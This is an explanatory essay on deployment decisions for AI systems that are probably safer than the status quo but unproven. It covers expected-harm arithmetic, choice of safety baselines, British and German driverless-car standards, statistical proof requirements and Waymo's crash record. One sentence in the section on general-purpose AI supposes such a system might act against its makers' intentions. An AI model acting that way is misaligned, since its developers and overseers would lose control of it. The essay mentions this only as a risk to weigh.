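# When to deploy an AI system that is probably safer than the status quo but unproven

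## The choice between deploying now and waiting

People who build or regulate AI systems sometimes have to choose between deploying a system now and waiting for more evidence, when either choice may lead to deaths. The system may do a dangerous job, such as driving, better than people do, but nobody has yet gathered the evidence to show it. If a regulator allows the system and it turns out to be worse than people, it will cause deaths that would otherwise have been avoided. Holding back a system that would have been better also leads to avoidable deaths, but they have familiar causes and usually nobody connects them to the decision. Drug regulators have faced versions of this problem for decades, and work on it draws on statistics, decision theory and ethics.

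The *status quo* here means what will keep happening if the new system is not used, including the harm that people now cause or fail to prevent. A system is *unproven* as long as evidence from real use cannot rule out, at a stated level of confidence, that it is worse than the human or existing standard of comparison. An unproven system could be far safer than any human and still stay unproven for years, because serious accidents are rare and it takes a long time to observe enough of them.

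### Three systems

Driverless cars are the best documented case. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had driverless taxis in 14 cities by September 2026. That month it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone, about 51,000 a day, according to state regulator's data reported in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). So for cars the choice is mostly about how fast to expand, onto which roads, and whether to admit companies with less safety data. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, who all work at Waymo, wrote in December 2025 in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* that only Waymo had published enough data for a rigorous statistical analysis of its safety. Still,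 safety is fairly easy to measure in driving, because the job is narrow and both crashes and miles can be counted.

Medical diagnosis is a harder case. Microsoft's MAI-DxO requests information, orders tests and revises its working diagnosis as results come in. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that it found the expected diagnosis 83% of the time in a benchmark that included 304 complex cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians using textbooks and online references and 22% for physicians without them. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians scored 47%.

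Those are large gaps, but the cases were simulations, the physicians worked alone without specialist teams, and nobody measured whether any patient would have fared better. A correct diagnosis may not help a patient whose disease is untreatable, and an accuracy score counts a harmless error the same as a fatal one. Microsoft plans a study with Beth Israel Deaconess, a Boston hospital, but has given no start date. Until the results are available, doctors will keep seeing patients, and if the benchmark result carries over even in part, they will keep missing diagnoses that the system would have caught. The American Medical Association had already taken a cautious position in August 2026, when it insisted in a framework that doctors remain central to patient care (Owens, 2026, *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*).

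A very capable general-purpose AI system can write software, advise patients, help run experiments and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Because it has no single job, we can't compare its safety with one figure for the harm people cause now. It might speed up the search for a cancer drug, but it might also help somebody attack a power grid, or act against its makers' intentions in a way they failed to foresee. The extreme case is a superintelligent system, one that outperforms people at nearly everything, whose failure could affect everyone alive.

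### Waiting has victims too

American roads are the clearest example of a status quo that kills. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, estimates that 36,640 people died in traffic crashes in 2025, or about 100 a day (*Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025*, 2026). The figure for 2024 is 39,254, or about 107 a day. (Some sources, including Scanlon and colleagues, still use an earlier estimate of 39,345, or 108 a day.) NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* gives an estimate of 16,750 for January to June 2026, or about 93 a day, though the first half of the year usually has fewer deaths than the second.

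Delaying driverless cars could cause only some of these deaths, and well below the full national toll, because no company could replace every human driver within a year, whatever regulators allowed, and nobody thinks the replacement would bring deaths to zero. Roads are also getting safer without them. Deaths fell from 43,230 in 2021 to the 2025 figure while driverless cars were still far too few to explain much of the drop, and each such improvement slightly reduces the number of deaths that waiting could cause. But even if delay accounted for only a tenth of the 2025 toll, that would be more than 3,600 deaths.

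For airbags, we have estimates of both the people a new device killed and the people who would have died without it. Engineers proposed the first designs in the 1950s, and General Motors put airbags on the road in the early 1970s. Some early designs endangered certain occupants, such as people sitting out of position, and manufacturers later changed them. Scanlon and colleagues cite an estimate that airbags had caused 320 deaths by the start of 2009, and another that frontal airbags saved 50,457 lives in the United States between 1975 and 2017. That is roughly 150 people saved for each one killed. Waiting for an airbag that would never kill anyone would have been a terrible decision. However, nobody deciding in the early 1970s had either number, and a technology that people still use fifty years later is bound to look good in hindsight. The history of airbags shows that deaths from a new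 device aren't enough reason to reject it, but a regulator can't use that history to determine whether the next device will save more people than it kills.

### The city example

Suppose human drivers kill 100 people a year in a city, and a company offers to replace all of those drivers with a driverless fleet. The city's experts think there is an 80% chance that the fleet would kill 50 people a year, and a 20% chance that it has a flaw that testing missed, in which case it would kill 130.

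The usual way to boil this down to one number is *expected harm*: multiply the deaths in each case by the probability of that case, and add the results. For the new fleet that gives

0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 130 = 40 + 26 = 66.

Deployment lowers expected deaths from 100 a year under human drivers to 66, saving 34 lives. An 80% chance of saving 50 people is an expected gain of 40 lives, and a 20% chance of losing 30 more is an expected loss of 6. In a typical year, the city will see either about 50 deaths or about 130. The 66 is the average that would result if many cities took the same gamble, and it gives every death equal weight, regardless of who dies or how.

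Now suppose a rival company offers a fleet with a 90% chance of killing 50 people a year and a 10% chance of killing 1,000. This is not an absurd pair of numbers. Human drivers make their mistakes one at a time, while every car in a fleet may run the same software, so that a single bad update could reach all of them on the same morning. The rival's expected toll is

0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 45 + 100 = 145.

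| | More likely case | Less likely case | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 100 | – | 100 |
| New fleet | 50 (80%) | 130 (20%) | 66 |
| Rival fleet | 50 (90%) | 1,000 (10%) | 145 |

The rival is more likely than the new fleet to be safer than human drivers, but it would be expected to kill 45 more people a year than human drivers do. A system can therefore be probably safer without being safer in expectation. Knowing that a system has a 90% chance of being safer than people is useful, but it isn't enough to decide whether to deploy it.

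People often confuse three questions here: how likely the system is to be better than people, how much better or worse it might be, and how strong the evidence is for each estimate. The city's figures cover only the first two. They don't include where the 10% for the rival came from or what would happen if it is wrong.

For the new fleet, the experts could be underestimating the chance of the hidden flaw by a factor of three and deployment would still be the better choice, since that chance would have to rise from 20% to above 62.5% before the expected toll passed 100. For the rival, the expected toll passes 100 when the chance of disaster is a little over 5%. An expert who puts that chance at 4% gets an expected toll of 88 and should favor deployment, while a colleague who puts it at 10% gets 145 and should oppose it. Testing probably could not settle which of them is right about a flaw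 that nobody has yet seen.

Public argument about driverless cars tends to switch between these questions. In *AI vs. Human Drivers* (December 2025), the security technologist Bruce Schneier presented two pieces that both compare the cars to a drug on trial but reach opposite conclusions. A neurosurgeon in *The New York Times* pointed out that researchers stop a trial early when a treatment works so well that giving anyone a placebo would be unethical, and argued for expanding driverless cars quickly on the same ground. The second writer, who co-wrote the book *Driving Intelligence: The Green Book*, replied, in effect, that a drug trial with so many deaths would have stopped long ago, and that no drug company may excuse a death by saying that people die of cancer anyway.

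Schneier found both arguments compelling. The second is weak statistically because it counts crashes without a comparison. Deaths among patients on a new cancer drug count against the drug only if they exceed the deaths in the comparison group. The argument is stronger on procedure, because patients in a trial have agreed to take part under a plan written in advance, and a pedestrian crossing in front of a driverless taxi has not. The neurosurgeon's argument depends on the strength of the evidence. Stopping a trial early for benefit makes sense once the results are overwhelming, but the two sides disagree about whether they are.

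### Risk, ambiguity and deep uncertainty

A decision is made under *risk* when the decision-maker knows the probabilities, as with a fair die. Deaths from human driving come close to this. NHTSA puts the 2025 rate at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, and nobody expects next year's rate to be five times that.

*Ambiguity* is uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. Suppose the city's experts think the chance of a hidden flaw might be 5% or might be 35%, and find the two equally credible. The average is still 20%, so the expected toll is still 66, just as it would be if the 20% came from a decade of records. Some people think the two cases should be treated alike, because a city can only act on its best estimate. Others think a poorly supported 20% should count more heavily against the fleet than a well-supported one.

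In the stronger case of *deep uncertainty*, the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model or the right probabilities. One engineer may treat crashes as separate events, so that a million safe rides are good evidence about the next million. Another may think the main danger is a fault common to every car, which might not show up in the record until it causes a crash. More precise estimates won't settle the disagreement, because the engineers would interpret the same million rides differently. Nor can they average their answers, because they haven't agreed on how much weight to give each model.

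A real system can fall under more than one of these headings. A large driverless fleet is approaching ordinary risk for minor crashes on streets it has driven for years, but there is still a good deal of ambiguity about deaths, which are much rarer. MAI-DxO has precise scores on its benchmark, but how well it would perform in a hospital ward is ambiguous. With very capable general-purpose AI, experts disagree about which disasters are possible at all, and any estimate of the expected toll will mostly reflect the assumptions behind it.

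### Undoing a mistake, and releasing a little

Suppose the city no longer has to accept or refuse a fleet for the whole year, but can recognize a failure and withdraw the rival's cars after 200 deaths. At a rate of 1,000 deaths a year, that takes about ten weeks. Human drivers then return and kill another 80 people by the end of the year. The bad case now kills 280 people instead of 1,000, and the rival's expected toll drops from 145 to 73, comfortably better than human drivers, even though the cars are the same. But withdrawal only helps this much if the deaths arrive gradually, rather than a thousand in one morning, and if the city still has drivers to call back. It is impossible for some releases, such as an AI model that strangers can download, because its maker cannot get the copies back.

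Release can also be partial. In January 2026 Utah announced a program that lets an AI system take part in decisions on prescription renewals for patients with chronic conditions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes it as the first state-approved program of its kind in the country. In October the state went further and let an app from the startup Nolla Health examine patients and prescribe for them, according to TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients* (2026). The Nolla program runs for one year, covers only mild-to-moderate acne, and limits the AI to eight topical treatments. Doctors check the first 100 prescriptions before they go to the pharmacy. For the next 400 patients, a doctor reviews the prescriptions afterwards, once a week. After that, a doctor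 reviews at least 10% of prescriptions once a month.

The company's chief executive told reporters that the drugs' side effects are limited to local irritation or dryness. If so, Utah risks very little to learn how the system behaves. The same steps would be much less reassuring for heart medication, where the AI could easily harm none of 500 closely watched patients even if it would kill one in every few thousand.

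## Safer than what: the choice of baseline

Most arguments for driverless cars start from the claim that they will be safer than human drivers. Lundgren (2020), in *Safety requirements vs. crashing ethically*, calls this the "safety argument" and complains that philosophers have spent too much time on whom a car should hit when it can't avoid a crash, and too little on how safe it should have to be. The city example compared the fleet with the city's current drivers, who cause 100 deaths a year. A fleet that is safer than this baseline may not be safer than others.

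### From the average driver to zero harm

The average driver is the obvious baseline, since a driverless fleet replaces roughly average driving. But the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Goodall (2021), in *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles*, points out that a car with the average crash rate is safer than a drunk driver but more dangerous than a sober one.

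Goodall estimated how much less often people crash when they are sober, rested, attentive and cautious. The data came from a study that used cameras and sensors to record more than 3,500 American drivers over three years, during ordinary driving as well as crashes. Drivers met all four conditions in about 18.7% of the driving sampled but only 12.3% of the crashes. Their crash rate under those conditions was about 13.5 per million miles, a third lower than the overall rate of 20.2.

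Almost all of the difference between the average driver and a sober, attentive one comes from paying attention. Excluding drunk driving alone lowers the crash rate by only half a percent. However, these figures cover every crash, including low-speed bumps that did no damage, and alcohol plays a much bigger part in fatal crashes. So the sober, attentive driver's fatal crash rate is probably more than a third below the average.

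A city that refuses a driverless fleet doesn't have to leave human driving as it is, either. It could promote cars that brake automatically in an emergency, or require speed limiters and alcohol detectors, neither of which was mandatory in new American cars when Goodall wrote. So another possible baseline is the best available alternative, which for some passengers is a bus. In Goodall's figures for 2008 to 2017, people in cars died at a rate of 0.28 per 100 million passenger-miles, compared with 0.015 for people on buses. A driverless taxi that was 80% safer for its occupants than an ordinary car would still be nearly four times as dangerous for them as the bus. (Buses do kill people outside the vehicle about twice as often per mile as cars, but they also carry more passengers.)

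The strictest baseline is zero serious harm. Vision Zero, a road safety policy that began in Sweden, aims to eliminate deaths and serious injuries, though not every crash. Lundgren gives the example of a roundabout, which normally has more accidents than an intersection, but mostly minor ones. Zero is a sensible long-term aim for a whole road system. But if the city required it of each new vehicle before allowing it on the road, no vehicle available today would qualify. The city would be left with human drivers, who also fail to meet that standard, with 100 deaths a year.

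People often apply this baseline without noticing. *Autonomous cars do not have to turn Britain into an America-style...* (O'Malley, 2026) reports that after a Waymo taxi and a motorbike collided in South London in June 2026, many people online took a photograph of the scene as conclusive proof that driverless cars are dangerous. A single collision can prove that only if the acceptable number of collisions is zero.

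The table below compares the new fleet from the city example with these baselines. The fleet's expected toll is 66 deaths a year, or 50 if it has no hidden flaw. The figure for sober, attentive drivers comes from applying Goodall's one-third reduction to deaths, and the figure for driver assistance is invented.

| Baseline | Deaths a year | New fleet, expected toll of 66 | New fleet without the flaw, 50 |
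|---|---|---|---|
| Average drivers | 100 | passes | passes |
| Sober, attentive drivers | 67 | barely passes | passes |
| Human drivers with modern assistance | 60 | fails | passes |
| Zero serious harm | 0 | fails | fails |

If the only aim is fewer deaths, the relevant baseline is what will happen if the city refuses the fleet. Suppose the fleet would kill 80 people a year. That is worse than sober, attentive drivers would do, but the city's actual drivers would kill 100. Refusal then means 20 more deaths a year, unless it leads to something better, such as the company fixing the fleet sooner or the city installing driver assistance. A strict baseline can prompt such improvements, but the city can't be sure how other people will respond.

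The average driver can also be the wrong baseline, because the system may replace drivers who are better or worse than average. A driverless taxi service that mostly takes people home from bars may be replacing some very bad driving, while one that competes with professional chauffeurs on weekday mornings has to drive more safely to be an improvement.

### What German and British authorities chose

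In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport ministry concluded that regulators should license automated driving only if it promises at least to reduce harm compared with human driving, which the commission called "a positive balance of risks". It kept the prevention of all harm as the goal, but held that risks that technology can't remove are no reason to block a system with a positive balance. The rule refers to human driving in general, so it doesn't settle whether the comparison is with average drivers or sober ones. The balance can also be positive even if one group of road users is worse off.

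Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to write safety principles with two aims. Authorized vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and Britain's roads should be safer with these vehicles than without them. "Careful and competent" is already the legal benchmark for human driving, as the Department for Transport notes in *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026), so courts and police didn't need a new concept.

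The two aims can conflict. If careful and competent drivers would kill 67 people a year in the city, a fleet that kills 80 would make the roads safer than they are now but fall short of the required standard. Britain would probably not allow the fleet, and 20 more people would die each year as a result. A fleet might also drive as well as any careful human but draw so many passengers from trains and buses that more people died on the roads.

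Before the Act, the law reform bodies for England and Wales and for Scotland considered three safety standards for self-driving vehicles: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. Everyone they consulted agreed that the vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but opinions differed on anything more precise, and the reformers left the choice to ministers.

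In June 2026 ministers put a draft to consultation that sets the standard at "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers, the lowest level that the Act allows. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), the consultation document, gives these reasons against the alternatives:

- **A higher standard:** nobody had defined one that regulators could measure, and the behaviors people suggested for it were mostly the same ones they expected of a careful and competent driver. It would also go beyond a planned United Nations regulation on automated driving, which uses the same benchmark, and so delay the vehicles and any lives they save.
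- **A numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions:** British trials are too small to show in the near future whether a vehicle meets it, and collision statistics arrive too late to help with the decision to authorize.
- **Zero collisions:** this is unrealistic, because driverless cars may bring new risks of their own, especially in traffic shared with human drivers.

The department had earlier asked for evidence and summarized the 80 responses in a companion document, also titled *Automated vehicles* (2026). Some respondents thought that a careful and competent standard amounted to accepting the current number of deaths. As the department understands the phrase, it doesn't, because the current number includes the victims of drunk and distracted drivers. Stronger objections were that machines can see in every direction and don't get tired, so matching a good human driver may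 be asking too little of them.

The department proposes to judge vehicles by their behavior, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to bad weather. It assumes that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the fleet as a whole will be as safe as such drivers. That assumption is the weakest part of the proposal. Some respondents warned that automated vehicles may vary less than humans do, and so may be consistently wrong in certain situations. The city's hidden flaw would be this kind of fault, and a fleet could have it and still pass every behavioral test. The Act requires annual monitoring of the fleet's performance, but that can reveal the flaw only after deployment.

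The standard is still a draft. The department accepted comments until 9 September 2026, and in its announcement, *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026), it promised a higher safety standard than that of the average human driver. ITS UK, a transport technology industry body, supported the draft principles in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). The minister Simon Lightwood told Parliament in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) that the government would put the final version to a vote in 2027, depending on the outcome of the consultation.

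### How much safer people want machines to be

In a 2019 survey that Goodall describes, Liu, Yang and Xu asked 499 residents of Tianjin, China, what rate of traffic deaths they would accept. Each person answered about either human-driven or driverless cars, so nobody compared the two directly. Half of those asked about human drivers would accept 0.20 deaths per 100 million miles, while half of those asked about driverless cars would accept only 0.028, about a seventh as many.

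This is harder to compare with real drivers. The American rate in 2018 was 1.13 deaths per 100 million miles, so these respondents seem to have wanted driverless cars to be 40 times safer. But the survey's instructions gave an American rate only about a quarter as high as the true one, and compared with that rate, respondents were asking for cars about ten times safer. Liu and colleagues concluded that a 75 to 80% reduction would make the risk tolerable and that a 99% reduction would make it broadly acceptable.

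Most people have no intuition for numbers this small, so Nees, also in 2019, asked 504 online participants where a driverless car should rank among all drivers before being allowed on public streets. Of these, 81% rated themselves safer than the median driver. The median participant wanted the car to be about nine percentile points safer than they rated themselves, and most participants wanted it between the 95th and 99th percentiles. As Goodall points out, so many people go through life without a crash that a car held to the 99th percentile might never be allowed one. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan argued in 2021 that this overconfidence helps explain why people demand such a high level of safety from driverless cars.

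British surveys suggest the same. In DG Cities' *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles*, 3.7% of respondents would use a driverless car that was slightly less safe than a competent and careful driver. The share rose to 36.8% if the car was equally safe, 56.5% if it was slightly safer, and about three in four if it was much safer.

The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) reports on six workshops with 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk, with separate sessions for drivers and non-drivers. The share of participants who thought "careful and competent" was a reasonable benchmark for driverless cars rose from 37.9% before the workshops to 72.6% afterwards. Most participants rejected the average driver as a standard, and they became more supportive of "careful and competent" once they understood that it meant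 better than average.

It is unclear how much better than average careful and competent driving is. The workshops used a graph that placed it well above the average, and the researchers recommend defining it as the standard of the very best drivers. One participant thought that half of all drivers already met it. If it only means being sober and paying attention, Goodall's estimate suggests that crashes would fall by about a third. In that case, the workshop participants may have endorsed a stricter standard than the one they will get.

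These surveys are useful evidence about what people will ride in, but weaker evidence about what a regulator should allow. Respondents can ask for a car that is 99% safer without giving anything up. It would be more useful to ask them how many deaths from human driving they would accept while engineers tried to build that car.

### Aiming for ten or a hundred times safer

Philip Koopman, an engineer who specializes in the safety of automated vehicles, argues that driverless cars deployed at scale should be about ten times safer than human drivers, and that engineers should perhaps aim for a hundred. His reasons are that the human baseline varies by place, road and driver, that crashes by machines attract more publicity and larger lawsuits, and that deaths are too rare for a company to confirm its predictions before deployment. If optimistic predictions and bad luck account for a factor of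 ten, a design that engineers expected to be a hundred times safer than human drivers will still be ten times safer in practice.

The argument about prediction errors is a good one. If a company predicts that its fleet will kill 50 people a year in the city and underestimates by a factor of three, the fleet will kill 150, more than human drivers do. If it predicts 10 and makes the same mistake, the fleet will kill 30.

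But requiring that margin before deployment can lead to many avoidable deaths. Suppose human drivers cause 100 deaths a year and a company predicts that its fleet would cause 20, but there is some chance *p* that the true figure is 200. The expected number of deaths is 20 + 180*p*, which is below 100 as long as *p* is less than about 44%. If the prediction is right, a city that insists on a tenfold improvement has 80 more deaths for every year it waits. Publicity and lawsuits are mainly the company's problem, although a backlash that shut down a safer fleet would also lead to more deaths.

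Human drivers also limit how safe an automated car can be. Goodall notes that even a flawless driverless car would be hit by people driving badly. If 20 of every 100 deaths came from collisions that no automated car could avoid, a perfect fleet would be five times safer than human drivers, not ten. Counting only crashes that the automated car causes would avoid this problem, but someone would then have to assign blame for each crash. The Department for Transport cites an 85% reduction in serious-injury crashes for Waymo up to January 2025, and even that is a factor of less than seven. Koopman's margin is a good target for engineers, but a regulator who made it an entry requirement would probably have kept out Waymo, the best-documented fleet in the world.

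### A baseline that improves while the city waits

Human driving is also getting safer. The British government aims to cut the number of people killed or seriously injured on the roads by 65% by 2035, compared with 2022 to 2024. Suppose the city cuts deaths by the same proportion, in a straight line from 100 to 35 a year over ten years. If the new fleet's expected deaths stay at 66 a year, the fleet will be safer than human drivers for about five years and less safe after that.

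The city still has reason to deploy now. Deployment saves an expected 34 lives in the first year and a little over 100 before human drivers catch up, and most of those savings come early, so the city would lose them by spending three years on its decision. It should also check the fleet again after approving it. Some of the British respondents wanted the government to reassess its standard regularly too, although their reason was to allow for developments in the technology.

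A regulator also has to exclude from the baseline any improvement that depends on the system it is deciding whether to allow. The British government hopes that driverless cars will help it meet its road safety target. Its estimate of how safe the roads would be without them shouldn't include their share of the expected improvement.

### "A riskier rival will deploy anyway"

Developers sometimes argue that the baseline should be what a less careful competitor will do if they hold back. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has given a version of this argument for building advanced AI at all. It argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier.

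Suppose a company has a fleet with an expected toll of 120 deaths a year in the city, 20 more than human drivers. The rival fleet described earlier has an expected toll of 145. If the rival is certain to take over the city otherwise, the company can claim that its fleet would save 25 lives a year. If the rival would take over only with probability *q*, holding back leads to 100 + 45*q* expected deaths, so deployment helps only when *q* is above about 44%. This threshold assumes that the company's cars would keep the rival's out. If the two fleets split the city evenly instead, the expected toll would be 132.5, and deployment would help only when *q* is above about 72%.

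The rival can make the same argument. Two companies might each have a fleet that would kill 120 people a year, and each might think its own is a little safer than the other's. If each deploys because it expects the other to, both predictions come true, and 20 more people die every year than if neither had deployed. Four in five of the people Nees surveyed thought they drove more safely than the median driver, and there is no obvious reason to expect companies to be more modest when they compare themselves with their competitors.

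The city government can't use this excuse, because it can refuse both fleets and stay at 100 deaths a year. The argument is stronger where nobody has authority over all the competitors, as with AI developers in different countries. Even then, a developer who sincerely believes the argument should want a rule that stops everyone, since 100 deaths are better than 120 or 145. If it opposes such a rule, it should explain why the rule wouldn't work.

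## How much evidence counts as proof

Whatever baseline a regulator picks, someone has to show that the new system meets it. This is hard for road deaths because they are rare per mile driven. American drivers cause a little over one death per 100 million miles, so a fleet five times as dangerous would still have a better than even chance of driving its first 10 million miles without killing anyone.

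### The rule of three

Suppose a fleet has driven *n* miles without a death, and every mile carries the same small chance *r* of one. The chance of getting through all *n* miles without a death is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which is almost exactly e^(−*rn*) when *r* is small. The higher *r* is, the less likely such a clean record becomes. The usual convention is to rule out any *r* that would produce the record less than 5% of the time. The boundary is where

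e^(−*rn*) = 0.05, so *rn* = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and *r* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*: with no deaths in *n* miles, the 95% upper bound on the death rate is about 3/*n*. A fleet that has gone 100 million miles without a death could still have a true rate of 3 deaths per 100 million miles, nearly three times the human rate. (This doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below the bound. It means that a fleet with a rate above the bound would rarely have such a good record.)

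*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. It used a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and 3 divided by that rate is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's driverless car project, which later became Waymo, had 55 cars at the time and had driven 1.3 million miles in six years.

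The required mileage depends on how much confidence the regulator wants. At 50% confidence, which the car industry sometimes accepts for components, the fleet would need only 64 million miles, and at 99% it would need more than 420 million. These are best cases, since they apply only if nobody dies. After one death, the 95% upper bound on the death rate rises to about 4.7/*n*, and after two to 6.3/*n*, so the fleet would need 435 million or 578 million miles to pass. Even a fleet five times safer than human drivers would have only a 55% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death.

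Showing a small improvement takes far longer. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths on average, and a fleet that was 20% safer would cause about 43. Chance alone typically moves a count of 43 up or down by six or seven, so a gap of 11 is just enough to pass a 95% test. The safer fleet would still fail about half the time by chance. Kalra and Paddock calculated that it would need 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of passing, which would take their hundred cars 518 years. A 5% improvement would require 215 billion miles. Halving the improvement roughly quadruples the distance, because random variation grows only with the square root of the number of deaths.

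*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), a paper from the engineering society SAE, criticizes RAND and others for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. It proposes a method for records with zero to ten fatal crashes. The objection matters for a fleet that is much safer than human drivers, because it will have few deaths to count. It doesn't affect the figure of 275 million miles, which comes from a different formula, and it makes little difference to a test with more than 40 expected deaths.

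The larger problem is collecting the miles. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) warned that it might be impossible to gauge safety accurately until a great many driverless cars were on the road. If a regulator insists on this kind of proof before deployment, developers can't provide it, because they can only collect the evidence by deploying the cars.

### What Waymo's record shows

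Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a reduction in them can be detected sooner. Kalra and Paddock estimated that 161 million miles would be enough to detect a 20% reduction in injuries, and Waymo has now driven well over that distance.

The most useful independent study comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American car insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles with 222 billion miles of human driving in the same areas between 2021 and 2024, excluding freeways. Per mile, Waymo's cars were in 68% fewer crashes than human drivers (1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06) and 81% fewer injury crashes.

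To get these numbers, the researchers had to make two sets of records comparable. Companies had to tell federal regulators about almost any contact, even a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot, while human drivers fail to report about half of their crashes to the police. So the researchers read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving driverless-car companies and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for only 22%, including 64 crashes of Waymo cars with no human driver.

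That method is subjective, and the companies had redacted parts of nearly all the descriptions. But the researchers excluded 308 Waymo crashes as too minor, and about 139 of those exclusions would have to be wrong for Waymo's rate to reach the human one.

In September 2026, Waymo published figures for a much longer period, up to the end of June. Over 271 million miles, its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. They had about 3 of these more serious crashes, and the company estimated that human drivers would have had 58. The table sets Waymo's rates by city beside those from the IIHS study. Each cell gives crashes per million miles, first for Waymo and then for human drivers.

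| City | All reportable crashes, Teoh and colleagues | Injury crashes, Teoh and colleagues | Injury crashes, Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 / 4.63 | 0.25 / 1.33 | 0.56 / 1.95 |
| San Francisco | 1.56 / 2.40 | 0.31 / 1.27 | 0.67 / 6.71 |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 / 4.01 | 0.39 / 1.73 | 0.86 / 2.49 |
| Austin | 3.60 / 3.48 | 0 / 1.42 | 0.52 / 3.25 |
| Atlanta | – | – | 0.81 / 6.44 |
| All | 1.28 / 4.06 | 0.28 / 1.49 | 0.67 / 3.77 |

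We can set aside Austin in the IIHS study, because Waymo had only two crashes there. In San Francisco, Waymo's advantage for all reportable crashes was only 35%, which Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests may reflect inconsistencies in what counts as reportable to the police. Human drivers in San Francisco have the lowest injury rate of any city in the IIHS study but the highest of any city in Waymo's study, where their rate is more than five times as high.

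Waymo's analysts made two adjustments that help explain the difference. They raised the human rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report, and they gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, which tend to be dense and have more crashes. Both adjustments are reasonable, and both make Waymo look better. Without the first, the 82% reduction would be about 74%. Waymo's rate of 0.67 is still 55% lower than the IIHS figure of 1.49 for human drivers, which includes neither adjustment. So Waymo's cars have almost certainly been in fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, but the size of the gap depends a lot on how one calculates the human rate.

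Critics also point to gaps in the data. Waymo chooses where and when its cars drive, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the cars keep to pre-mapped urban roads. Nearly half of the Waymo crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with speed limits of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% of human crashes. Slow roads probably help Waymo's record, although a larger share of its crashes than of human crashes happened in the dark.

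Another complaint is that many of the cars are empty. In 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes, there was nobody in the car to injure, whereas a car with a human driver always has at least one person in it. Waymo replies that airbag crashes, which don't depend on whether anyone is on board, also fell by 82%. This answers the complaint well for the crash rate, but it does less to support the company's claim that at least 841 people avoided injury. That claim assumes that human drivers would have covered all the same miles, including those driven empty between passengers.

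The crash figures also leave out dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash. FOX 4's *Waymo robotaxi runs red light at busy Dallas intersection* quotes an Austin police lieutenant who was surprised that a driverless car had passed a school bus with its stop arm out. Even the IIHS study relies on Waymo for the number of miles, since no other company releases comparable figures. Cruise, which General Motors owned, had 50 reportable crashes in the same data, but nobody outside the company can calculate a crash rate from them. IIHS's president, David Harkey, accepts in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on a limited scale, but argues that the federal data isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

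### Proven on injuries, unproven on deaths

At 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly the American rate in 2024, human drivers would be expected to cause

271 million × 1.20 / 100 million = 3.25 deaths

over the distance Waymo has driven. If nobody had died, the rule of three would put the upper bound on Waymo's rate at about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles. That would just about beat the human rate for 2024, but it would be too close to the 2025 rate of 1.10 to count as an improvement.

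In fact there have been deaths. Reyes (2026), in *Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?*, lists three fatal crashes involving Waymo cars up to August 2026:

- **San Francisco, January 2025:** a collision between several vehicles, which NBC Bay Area described as the first fatal crash involving a driverless car. Early reports didn't blame the Waymo.
- **Tempe, Arizona, September 2025:** according to Waymo, a motorcycle hit the back corner of its car as the car slowed to turn, and another vehicle then struck the rider.
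- **Dallas, August 2026:** a human driver hit a man who was crossing outside a crosswalk, and FOX 4's *Pedestrian struck by 2 vehicles, including Waymo* reports that the impact pushed him into a Waymo coming the other way.

Reyes found no evidence establishing that Waymo's cars caused any of these deaths, and he has no obvious reason to go easy on the company, because he is an injury lawyer whose firm offers to take robotaxi cases. Two of the crashes fall within the 271 million miles. The Dallas crash doesn't, because it happened after June and in a city that the figures don't cover.

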